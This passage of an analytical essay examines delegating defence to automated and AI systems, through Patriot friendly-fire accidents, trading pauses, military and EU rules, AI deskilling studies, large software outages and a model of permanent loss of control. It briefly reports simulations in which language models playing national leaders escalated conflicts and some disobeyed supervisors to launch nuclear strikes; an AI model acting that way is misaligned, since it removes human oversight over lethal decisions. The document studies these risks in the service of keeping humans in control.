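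That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. People couldn't manage each interception in the time available, so crews switched to automatic. Hawley mentions reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot hit none of them, and the army came home confident in the system and kept using the automatic mode. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning that this would end badly, but failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

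So an exception made for one kind of target became the usual way to operate, and training shifted the same way. An army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had weakened.

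### One minute over Kuwait

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew fired. Both airmen died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes several failures that had to coincide:

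- The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have, and it was broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.
- The Tornado's identification system, which should have answered the battery's signal and marked the aircraft as friendly, had a fault that its crew didn't know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all the coalition's aircraft used.
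- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of what else was flying.

The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had focused more on reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system than on spotting false alarms. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. American investigators found no negligence and said the crew had followed the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

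People launched this missile, and according to the inquiry, the minute was theirs to use. But they had handed over the judgement that the object was a threat. They had no independent way to check that judgement in the time they had, and everything they had learned discouraged them from trying.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, similarly found that the Patriot system's operating procedure was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. But in the 30 days of the war, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

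That ratio makes even a very accurate system dangerous. The board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so two million times and the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million, it would make two mistakes, which is how many friendly aircraft Patriot shot down. But Patriot engaged only nine real missiles, so even with that low error rate, 2 of its 11 engagements, or 18%, would be against its own side. To decide whether to trust an alarm, a crew needs to know how often the system is right when it reports an attack, rather than how often it is right overall.

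The same report calls Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Eight of the nine interceptions clearly worked, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage. Supporters of automated defence can fairly point out that the automatic mode did what the army wanted it to do. But the army had left it running when real attacks were rare and many friendly aircraft were flying.

### A pause that ended in a launch

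After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any missile was fired. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the batteries could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered a battery to bring its launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or didn't remember that a battery in automatic mode would fire as soon as a launcher was available. The interceptor flew towards the false track, but its onboard seeker found a US Navy F-18, and it destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

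The commanders had added a human decision in the right place, but the person making it misunderstood what it meant. An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews in both cases had done what the army trained them to do.

### How people took the authority back

After the second accident, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. From then on a battery needed specific permission for each shot. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

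This counts against the claim that people never take back judgement they have delegated. The army had relied on the automatic mode for 12 years, and an order from outside the army ended this during the same war. Three deaths had made the problem impossible to ignore, and the Air Force did not have to defend the army's earlier choices.

But the order also did little harm, because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission to fire, so the restriction more or less took Patriot out of the war. Had the attacks continued, the Air Force would have had to choose between losing more of its own aircraft and leaving troops exposed, and it might well have given the authority back. The case shows that people can reclaim emergency powers once the emergency has passed, but not that they can do so while they still need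 the protection.

The army itself changed less. It accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley says it did not lengthen training substantially, and that crews in later tests still made mistakes like those of 2003 when events departed from the script. He also complains that officials accepted little more than somebody sitting at the console as meeting the requirement for "positive human control". Hawley had predicted these accidents and has reason to stress that he was right, but the Defense Science Board independently called for more operator control.

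He would keep the automatic mode, because a large salvo could overwhelm operators who insist on approving each shot. He thinks trusting the machine too little is also a mistake.

### Five seconds without trading

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with investors already nervous about Greece's debts, one firm used an automated program to sell about $4 billion of E-Mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Other traders sold too, and the index fell about 3% in four minutes, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

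At 2:45:28 p.m., a safeguard called Stop Logic paused E-Mini trading on CME Group's exchange for five seconds. The regulators' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), quoted in Drum (2010), describes how selling pressure then eased, buyers became more interested, and prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33. CME Group (2010) explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and credits those orders with the recovery.

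The timing is persuasive evidence that the pause helped, although CME was praising its own safeguard and one afternoon can't show what would have happened without it. SEC (2010) slides also date the start of the rebound to the pause. Prices rose even though the firm whose selling had set off the fall kept its program selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

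Few people can read a market and reach a decision in five seconds. Most of the orders that helped probably came from other programs, so the pause did more to break a chain reaction than to restore human judgement. People intervened later, over the following weeks, when exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades they considered mistaken.

Some of those trades came from a second crisis, which began in individual shares around when the E-Mini stopped falling. Shares had no equivalent pause that covered every exchange. The regulators found that many firms' own trading systems had paused when prices fell suddenly, which protected each firm but removed buyers from the market. Some shares sold for a penny. A pause can therefore make a crisis worse if some participants stop while others continue.

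Regulators responded with longer pauses that applied to everybody. Schapiro (2010), then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told senators she was working with the exchanges on limits to how far a share's price could move before trading stopped. In the trial that followed, if the price of any S&P 500 share moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes, which is long enough for a person to check for news. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after a major event.

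### Deciding and stopping the clock

Patriot's computer had to identify objects, and its mistakes killed people. Stop Logic only had to detect that trading was moving dangerously fast, without identifying the seller, working out the right price or choosing who should lose money. A false alarm would have delayed trading by only five seconds.

The two machines also differ in how authority returns to people. The pause ended automatically, and everyone could then trade as before. Patriot's automatic mode stayed on until someone with enough power turned it off, which happened only after 12 years and two accidents. People regain authority by default when a machine pauses activity for a fixed time, but they have to take it back from a machine that makes decisions.

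Pausing works only where it is safe for things to stay as they are. During a trading halt, everybody keeps what they own, but an incoming missile keeps coming while its target's defenses are paused. The exchange could also stop both buyers and sellers, while a commander can hold back only one side of a battle. Someone also has to design the restart carefully. The standby order for Patriot launchers was a kind of pause, and lifting it led to a missile being fired.

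Cyber defence lies between the two. When the hypothetical hospital's agent isolates a machine, it makes a decision that stands until someone restores the machine. The hospital could instead let the agent block new connections between departments for five minutes while it pages an analyst. Machines could continue their existing work, and the block would expire unless a person extended it. A mistaken block would delay a blood result by about five minutes instead of an hour.

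An intruder who learned of the rule could trigger repeated blocks until frustrated staff switched the rule off. The hospital would need to limit repeated blocks. It would also need someone on duty to answer the page, because five minutes is of little use if nobody is there that night. Still, where a short delay is safe, the hospital can get much of the speed it wants without letting the agent decide who the intruder is. Measures like this could be the first responses that people approve in advance.

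### What the Pentagon's rules exempt

Patriot's history suggests that a rule should control which emergencies a machine may act in and how long it may keep acting. The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The text, dated 25 January 2023, requires systems that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For most autonomous weapons, three senior officials must also give approval before formal development and again before use.

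In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update this policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, which carries a Bloomberg report. That deadline fell in September, so a newer text may change the exemptions in the 2023 version:

| Use | Does the directive apply? | Is senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous cyber operations, including defence | No | No |
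| Intercepting missiles aimed at a staffed base, with an operator supervising | Yes | No |
| Using the same system on its own against people | Yes | Yes |
| An autonomous weapon for an urgent military need | Yes | Yes, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives it |

The cyber exclusion covers "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" without distinguishing attack from defence. The directive's requirements for human judgement and senior review therefore do not apply to these capabilities. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the policy at the time, told DefenseScoop (2023) that several other policies govern military cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement to the directive.

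The exemption for missile defence covers only local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that are too fast or too numerous. The targets must be equipment, not people. An operator must be able to step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Testing, training and legal review still apply, and officials must record why they think a system qualifies. Commanders may not use or modify an exempt system for other purposes without specific approval.

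That last condition would have helped with part of the Patriot problem, because a commander would have to ask permission to extend an automatic mode from missiles to crewed aircraft. But the exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. The crew that shot down the Tornado intended to hit a missile, and so did the officer who ordered the launchers to ready. So a battery set up for the permitted purpose could repeat both accidents.

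The exemption also has no end date. A weapon must finish each engagement within the time its commander intends, but nobody has to renew the standing permission to use it. If the threat shrinks from fifty missiles a day to one a month, the automatic mode can stay on. The urgent waiver has no end date either. A time limit would make it harder for an emergency power to become routine, as Patriot's did after 1991.

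Outsiders can't easily tell how well the review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review introduced by the original 2012 directive. When campaigners asked about this in 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. The military may have built nothing that needed review, relied on exemptions, or kept the reviews secret.

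### Europe's exemption for cyber security

The European Union's AI Act leaves a similar gap for a different reason. It requires human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components used to run critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supplies. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" from that category. The Act would therefore not require human oversight of an AI agent that only defends a water company's network, unless the agent was high-risk on other grounds.

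The word "solely" limits the exclusion. If the agent also monitored water pressure and shut valves to protect the pipes, it would have a second purpose, and the company could hardly rely on the recital. A harder case is an agent used only for cyber security that cuts off the computer controlling the valves, because this defensive act could disrupt the whole city's water supply. A court might treat such an agent more strictly, since recitals guide how courts interpret a law but create no duties themselves.

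Under the exclusion, companies may still use human oversight and must still follow other laws, including those on cyber security. The EU has postponed the duties for this group of high-risk systems until December 2027, so the exclusion makes little practical difference for now. Military systems are outside the Act altogether.

Both exemptions have a sensible motive, since a slow approval process could leave a base or a water company undefended. But lawmakers have set the weakest requirements for human control where the pressure to remove people is strongest.

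### Wider authority in 2026

The Pentagon has since begun planning for machines to initiate actions in areas other than missile defence. In April 2026 it revised its doctrine for choosing targets, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The revised doctrine says that a person currently starts each action, but it anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

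The hypothetical hospital made the same change, for the same reason, when it dropped the approval step. But the passage is in a chapter about the future and authorises no particular weapon, and the doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

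Whether the official and the doctrine contradict each other depends partly on definitions. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. On the reading most favourable to the Pentagon, every operator of a Patriot in automatic mode is in control because he can stop it.

Defence against drones is adding to the pressure. In November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance to speed up the approval of weapons that destroy them (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Buying weapons faster can leave less time to find out how crews and software behave together, though it doesn't remove the person who fires the weapon. The Pentagon is also setting up a command for autonomous warfare. Hegseth proposed it in October, and two months later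 an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A permanent command will have budgets and careers that depend on autonomous weapons, which could make it harder to move away from them later.

### A supplier that refused

Companies that make AI can set their own limits on its use, but those limits may not hold if a customer objects. Anthropic would not let the US government use its models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. On 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump and Hegseth responded by designating the company a threat to the supply chain, banning it from government contracts, and barring contractors from using its products, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026), an essay strongly critical of both the government and the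 AI industry.

The dispute was about who decides when people must stay in control. Anthropic had a point that a maker may know its model's weaknesses better than a general does, as Hawley knew Patriot's. The government also had a point, since voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's terms of service, and an army can't have a supplier withdrawing permission in the middle of a war. Letting either one decide gives little assurance to people who distrust both.

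One supplier's refusal also does little if another will take the work. Dispatches reports that xAI, Elon Musk's company, quickly agreed to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems. A limit binding on all suppliers would not put the most cautious one at a disadvantage, but it would require a law or a treaty.

The essay predicts that the government will have to back down because Claude is already deeply embedded in its systems and its contractors' systems. It gives no figures to support this. If the prediction is right, the government depends on Claude much as the hospital came to depend on its agent.

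### Asking a rival to keep its people

National rules don't remove the fear that a rival will automate faster. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, suggest turning that fear into a demand. They apply the argument about gradual disempowerment to armed forces and to civilian crisis work. For example, everyone could come to depend on a single AI system that watches hospital reports and wastewater for signs of an outbreak.

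Fujimoto and Benz propose that each country insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their military systems. They think a fully autonomous force that pursues military goals without compassion would be more dangerous than the enemy's officers, even though a country at war has no reason to trust those officers and would normally prefer its enemy to be slow and confused.

Their main example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. In September 1983, his computers reported five incoming American missiles. He distrusted the system and correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had also received a false alarm from a computer, but the army had trained them to trust it. Leaving the decision to a person helped only where that person felt able to reject the computer's warning. One officer's good judgement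 doesn't prove that officers usually judge well, and if the attack had been real, dismissing it would have been a disaster for Petrov's own country. But the United States was safer because the Soviet Union had left the decision to someone who could doubt the computer's warning.

Fujimoto and Benz also cite simulations in which language models played national leaders. In a 2024 experiment, all five models escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly. In a 2025 experiment, some models disobeyed their supervisors and launched nuclear strikes. Those models are much weaker than today's, and a simulation may bring out behaviour that a real command system would not. The results are a reason to test newer models, but they don't show how those models would behave.

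Verification is the hardest part. Under a Cold War treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz admit that nobody has a similar instrument for AI. They compare the problem to that of the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system after decades of talks, partly because the same research serves peaceful and military purposes. Some critics object that inspections reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

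An inspector could check that a launcher has an operator and a button, but the Patriot batteries had both, so a useful agreement would also have to cover what operators can do: how much time they have, whether they see information from outside the system, and whether they may refuse without punishment. Each side could let observers feed false alarms into an exercise and count how many the operators reject. If the operators approved every one, they would not be a real check on the system. A country could still behave well in exercises and switch to automatic when war began, since changing software takes minutes and satellites can't detect it.

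The proposal is more promising than a ban on military AI because each country benefits directly from the other's restraint. But each would still like its own forces to be faster, so the demand works only if both accept it. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to develop the missing tools, including ways to monitor the computing power that military AI uses. They also call for research into when human influence becomes too weak to matter, and accept that people might not notice when this happens.

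Talking before they react is an easier first step for states than limits. If a military AI system causes an accident that looks like an attack, the country responsible will have to explain it quickly, but Fujimoto and Benz warn that there may be nobody who knows why the system did it or can promise that it won't happen again. They think that before countries deploy autonomous weapons, they need ways to communicate about such failures.

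Axios reported that in September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a broader dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. According to Reuters, Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Like the trading halt, a channel of this kind can give both sides time without anyone having to decide who is right. But the exchange could stop every trader at once, while a government using the channel can't stop the other side's weapons, and may not be able to stop even its own if they respond within seconds. If Soviet computers had been able to launch by themselves in 1983, Petrov's doubts would have come too late, and so would a call from Washington. The channel will therefore help most if both countries also keep their forces slow enough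 for someone to answer a call before weapons are launched.

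## Skills and fallback: whether delegated defence can be withdrawn

Taking authority back from a machine helps little unless someone or something else can do its work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people can delegate a great deal without being disempowered if they keep real decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The hypothetical hospital was left with only the formal right to switch off its agent. Whether other organisations end up in the same position depends on how fast people's skills fade and on what still works when the system stops.

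### Nineteen doctors in Poland

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks suspicious growths on the screen, and the centres switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after.

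The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

An observational study can't settle whether AI caused the fall, because other things changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The link with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and reason for the examination. But they had no record of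 how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks this omission could matter a great deal. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, which tends to happen when an unusually good quarter is followed by an ordinary one.

Some other results fit poorly with lost skill. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per examination hardly changed. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it was introduced. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

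Budzyń and colleagues also argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months. They argue this to rule out other changes over time, but it also makes a real loss of ability less likely. They guess that doctors who get used to help become less motivated and less focused without it. People can presumably recover from that faster than from forgetting how to do the job.

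A later trial in Norway supports this reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from their original rate.

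Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after AI is removed, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without, so they may never have relied on it. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase.

In defence, the Polish study resembles the case of analysts whose AI agent breaks down unexpectedly, while the Norwegian study resembles that of analysts whose hospital has removed the agent and given them months to readjust. An organisation that withdraws its AI in a crisis would be closer to the Polish case.

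There is little evidence beyond these studies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of clinicians losing skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that research on earlier technologies mostly provides evidence against skill loss.

Both studies also tested doctors who had started their careers without AI. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites a 1983 warning by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about automated systems that depend on people who once did the work by hand. She wrote that such systems were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". If she is right, an organisation could test its staff every year, find no decline, and still lose the skill when they retire.

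### What is known about security analysts

Nobody seems to have published a similar test of professional security analysts who work with AI for months and then investigate intrusions without it. The closest experiment suggests that people learn while working with AI. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people to tell genuine emails from phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into, for example, giving away a password. Some had a language model's help with the first three emails and judged the last three alone, and their accuracy kept rising. But accuracy also rose among those who worked in the opposite order, so practice may explain the improvement. With only three emails in each condition and a half-hour session, the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of a year of help.

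In a second experiment, 24 people looked for intrusions in network data. They had studied cyber security, but none worked as an analyst. They missed fewer attacks with the model's help, though in five cases they replaced a correct answer with the model's wrong one. Everyone worked alone first, so this experiment couldn't test what happens when the help ends.

Research inside real security teams tends to record how analysts use AI. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a study of 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. The largest share of queries, 31%, were requests for help understanding commands. The count doesn't show whether analysts were learning the commands or asking about the same ones repeatedly. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers worked as analysts in a security operations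 centre, built an AI agent there and watched their colleagues use it. Researchers could extend a study like that by switching the agent off for a week and measuring what the analysts missed.

The most alarming figures on skill loss are forecasts. In Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025), Pete Shoard of the consultancy Gartner writes that 75% of security teams will see their basic analysis skills erode by 2030, but he gives no data. Gartner's *AI’s Double-Edged Sword* predicts that half of enterprises will face "irreversible skill shortages" in at least two critical jobs by the same year. Gartner sells advice on such problems, and its forecasts shouldn't be counted alongside the Polish measurement. Surveys of people's fears don't measure skill either, including one reported by Scientific American in which 77% of American physicians worried about losing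 skills by relying too much on AI.

Teams can also lose skill suddenly, when skilled people leave. A commentary from ISC2 (2026), which certifies security professionals, warns against cutting senior analysts because they are the ones who can tell a breach from a badly configured machine. The hospital lost skill this way when it closed its night shift. Managers can detect this kind of loss by checking who is still on the payroll, without a clinical trial.

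### Two updates that went everywhere at once

Two large outages show how a widely used defence can fail suddenly. Each began when a company distributed a faulty file of a kind meant to help its defences keep up with attackers. Neither outage involved an AI agent or an attack.

CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs on customers' computers and watches for intruders. Between full versions of the program, the company sends out small files of detection instructions called Rapid Response Content. On 19 July 2024 it sent two of these files to Windows machines. According to The Hacker News (2024), they belonged to a new type of instruction for catching novel attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The instructions required 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing input, it crashed Windows, and many machines crashed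 again each time they restarted.

Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million devices were affected, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but it included computers at hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that hadn't yet received it, but staff had to repair many of the others by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online again by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

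CrowdStrike reports in its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) that it had stress-tested this type of instruction in March and then released four files of the type without trouble. In July, a bug in its automatic checker let the bad file through. The company released the file because it trusted the checker, the March test and the earlier successes. It says it has since added tests and more stages of deployment.

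The need for speed explains part of this. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of those machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But attackers using the new technique would have had an extra hour against everyone else, about twice the average breakout time. Loading the file on a single Windows computer, though, would probably have exposed the fault within minutes, so the need for speed hardly justifies skipping that test.

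The second outage hit Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for about a fifth of all websites, by common estimates. One of its defences uses a machine-learning model to score visitors on how likely they are to be bots, or automated programs. A "feature file" lists the characteristics the model should consider, and Cloudflare replaces it every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly.

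Cloudflare (2025) explains that on 18 November 2025, a change to a database's permissions filled a file used by its bot-detection model with duplicate entries and doubled the file's size. The file then went to every machine in the network. The software there failed because the file exceeded its size limit, not because the model made an error, and visitors to many sites saw only an error page.

The failures began at 11:20 UTC. Stas in Ops' *Cloudflare Incident* (2025) puts the main recovery at 14:30 and the full recovery at 17:06, so the worst lasted just over three hours and the whole outage nearly six. Engineers first suspected that somebody was flooding the network with traffic, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare outage was not caused by a cyber attack*. A company that regularly fights attacks may be slow to suspect a fault of its own. The engineers restored the network by putting back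 an earlier version of the file.

The file reached every machine within minutes because attackers move fast, but a computer can check a file's size in well under a second, so the need for speed doesn't explain why nothing rejected it first. Cloudflare had trusted the file because its own systems produced it. After the outage, the company decided to check such files as strictly as those that customers supply. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, as ThousandEyes notes. It followed a hurried change to protect customers from the React2Shell vulnerability.

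Some of Microsoft's AI agents might rewrite detection rules every hour. Agents that did this would send out far more updates than people do, and each update would need the kind of checks that CrowdStrike and Cloudflare lacked, but ordinary software can run those checks at any hour.

The outages are weaker evidence about whether customers could do without these companies. Within ten days, 99% of CrowdStrike's sensors were back online, but hardly anyone could have changed supplier in that time. A website that could bypass Cloudflare could get back online, but it lost Cloudflare's protection. Krebs on Security (2025) lists questions for companies to ask themselves afterwards, such as who approved emergency changes, whether staff moved work to personal devices, and whether "just for now" arrangements had become permanent. People who improvise a fallback during an outage can leave security gaps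 that last much longer than the outage.

### A five-year threat

A simple calculation shows how much the ability to withdraw can matter. Suppose that a country faces a threat for five years, perhaps until it has replaced its insecure software. In each of those years the threat has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, or 0.5% if the country delegates its defence to AI. Each year of delegation also brings a 1% chance that people lose control for good. All these figures are invented. The total risk is:

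**1 − (1 − yearly threat)⁵ × (1 − yearly loss of control)ⁿ**

where n is the number of years that delegation lasts.

| Choice | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | 1 − 0.98⁵ | 9.6% |
| Delegation that ends after five years | 1 − 0.995⁵ × 0.99⁵ | 7.3% |
| Delegation that lasts twenty years | 1 − 0.995⁵ × 0.99²⁰ | 20.2% |

Delegation is the safest choice if it ends with the threat, but by far the most dangerous if it doesn't. The country breaks even at about seven and a half years, so it has roughly two and a half years after the threat ends to resume control of its defence.

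The country also has to be fairly sure in advance that it will withdraw on time. Suppose it will either withdraw after five years or fail to withdraw for twenty. On these figures, delegating lowers the total risk only if the chance of withdrawing on time is above 82%. A country that put its chance at 70% would do better not to delegate at all.

If the threat also lasts twenty years, the risk is 33.2% without delegation and 26.0% with it, so permanent delegation is better than none. It is also better against the five-year threat if the yearly chance of losing control is below about 0.4%. Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics of automated defence depends on how long the threat will last and how likely loss of control is each year, and nobody has measured either.

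The model is heavily simplified. It assumes the chance of losing control is the same every year, whereas critics expect it to grow as dependence deepens, and those counting on trustworthy AI expect it to shrink. It treats catastrophe and permanent loss of control as equally bad and as unrelated, although an attacker who took over the defending AI could cause both at once. It also omits barriers that work without anyone's judgement, which might reduce the threat of catastrophe without adding to the risk of losing control.

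The model also assumes that withdrawal has no drawbacks and leaves people as capable as they were before delegating. If a new threat appears in year eight, a country whose people have lost the skills to defend it might face a yearly risk of 4% instead of 2%.

### Keeping a way back

An organisation can improve its chances of withdrawing delegated defence on time by maintaining a fallback that doesn't depend on the AI, keeping people who know the work, and regularly practising the switch to the fallback. All three cost money even when nothing goes wrong.

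A fallback has to survive whatever stopped the main system. A second AI agent is a poor fallback if it runs on the same model or in the same data centre. The CrowdStrike outage offers some evidence for using more than one operating system, because the faulty file didn't affect Linux or Mac computers, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. A hospital with a few of those computers in each department could have kept reading test results that day, but its staff would have to patch and understand more than one kind of system all year.

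People are the most flexible fallback, but also the most expensive. If the hypothetical hospital kept two analysts on duty for nine hours every night, it would pay about $394,000 a year (6,570 hours at $60 an hour). Ten hospitals could share the two analysts for about $39,000 each. That would work well if one hospital's agent failed, but if all ten used the same agent, a bad update could disable it at every hospital on the same night, and the two analysts would have to defend them all.

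Regular practice may not be enough to maintain people's skills. In the later period of the Polish study, doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI, and their results still fell. If AI was the cause, working without it about half the time didn't prevent the decline. Feedback might help, since a doctor who misses an adenoma may never find out. The hospital's analysts could work one shift in ten without seeing the agent's advice. The agent would still record its verdicts, and the hospital could compare them with the analysts' verdicts the next morning. To limit the danger during these shifts, the agent could step in if nobody had dealt with a suspected intruder within ten minutes.

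New analysts need separate attention because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns, people may never acquire the basic skills for tasks they hand to agents from the start. *Brainrot* (2026) raises the same concern and cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. A hospital could make recruits isolate machines by hand for their first few months, though they would be slower and need a senior colleague beside them.

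Training with realistic scenarios might also help maintain defenders' skills. *Toss If Perishable* (2026) describes such exercises, which researchers developed because senior analysts thought their junior colleagues lacked lasting skills such as critical thinking. The researchers observed and interviewed the trainees only briefly, so it is too early to say how well the skills last. The exercises should also include surprises, because Patriot crews still struggled with them in tests after 2003.

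Keeping skills is probably easier than rebuilding them. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, argues that removing a system doesn't bring back the abilities it displaced. The organisation may be short of skilled staff, have lost knowledge that nobody wrote down, and no longer trust its own people's judgement. An analyst who is out of practice might remember how to disconnect a hospital ward from the network but hesitate to do it.

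A rehearsed shutdown would test whether the fallback and the skills are good enough. Once a quarter, the hospital could switch the agent off for a night, bring in its analysts and have testers imitate an intruder. If the team contained the intruder in 20 minutes in January but took 45 in October, managers would learn that the team had become slower than the average criminal. The tests would require overtime and leave the hospital somewhat more exposed. If three serious intruders a year arrived on random nights, there would be about a 3% chance of one arriving on one of the four test nights, and staff could switch the agent back on if one did.

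There is little published evidence that such rehearsals work for AI defences. The Norwegian trial comes closest. Researchers deliberately removed an AI tool and measured how people did without it, but the tool only gave advice and nobody was attacking. A one-night rehearsal also can't show whether a team could cope without the AI for a month. Managers who expect a bad result may keep postponing the test.

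If the team hasn't passed a recent rehearsal, the hospital could keep the agent running but refuse it any new powers, and spend money on people until they pass. This would be safer than letting the agent's permissions lapse. A lapse would make rehearsals harder to postpone, but it would be dangerous to switch the agent off when the team has just failed and is least able to take over. Armies would have to be even more careful, because they can't leave a city without air defence for a night as a test. They could take one battery at a time out of automatic mode while others covered for it.
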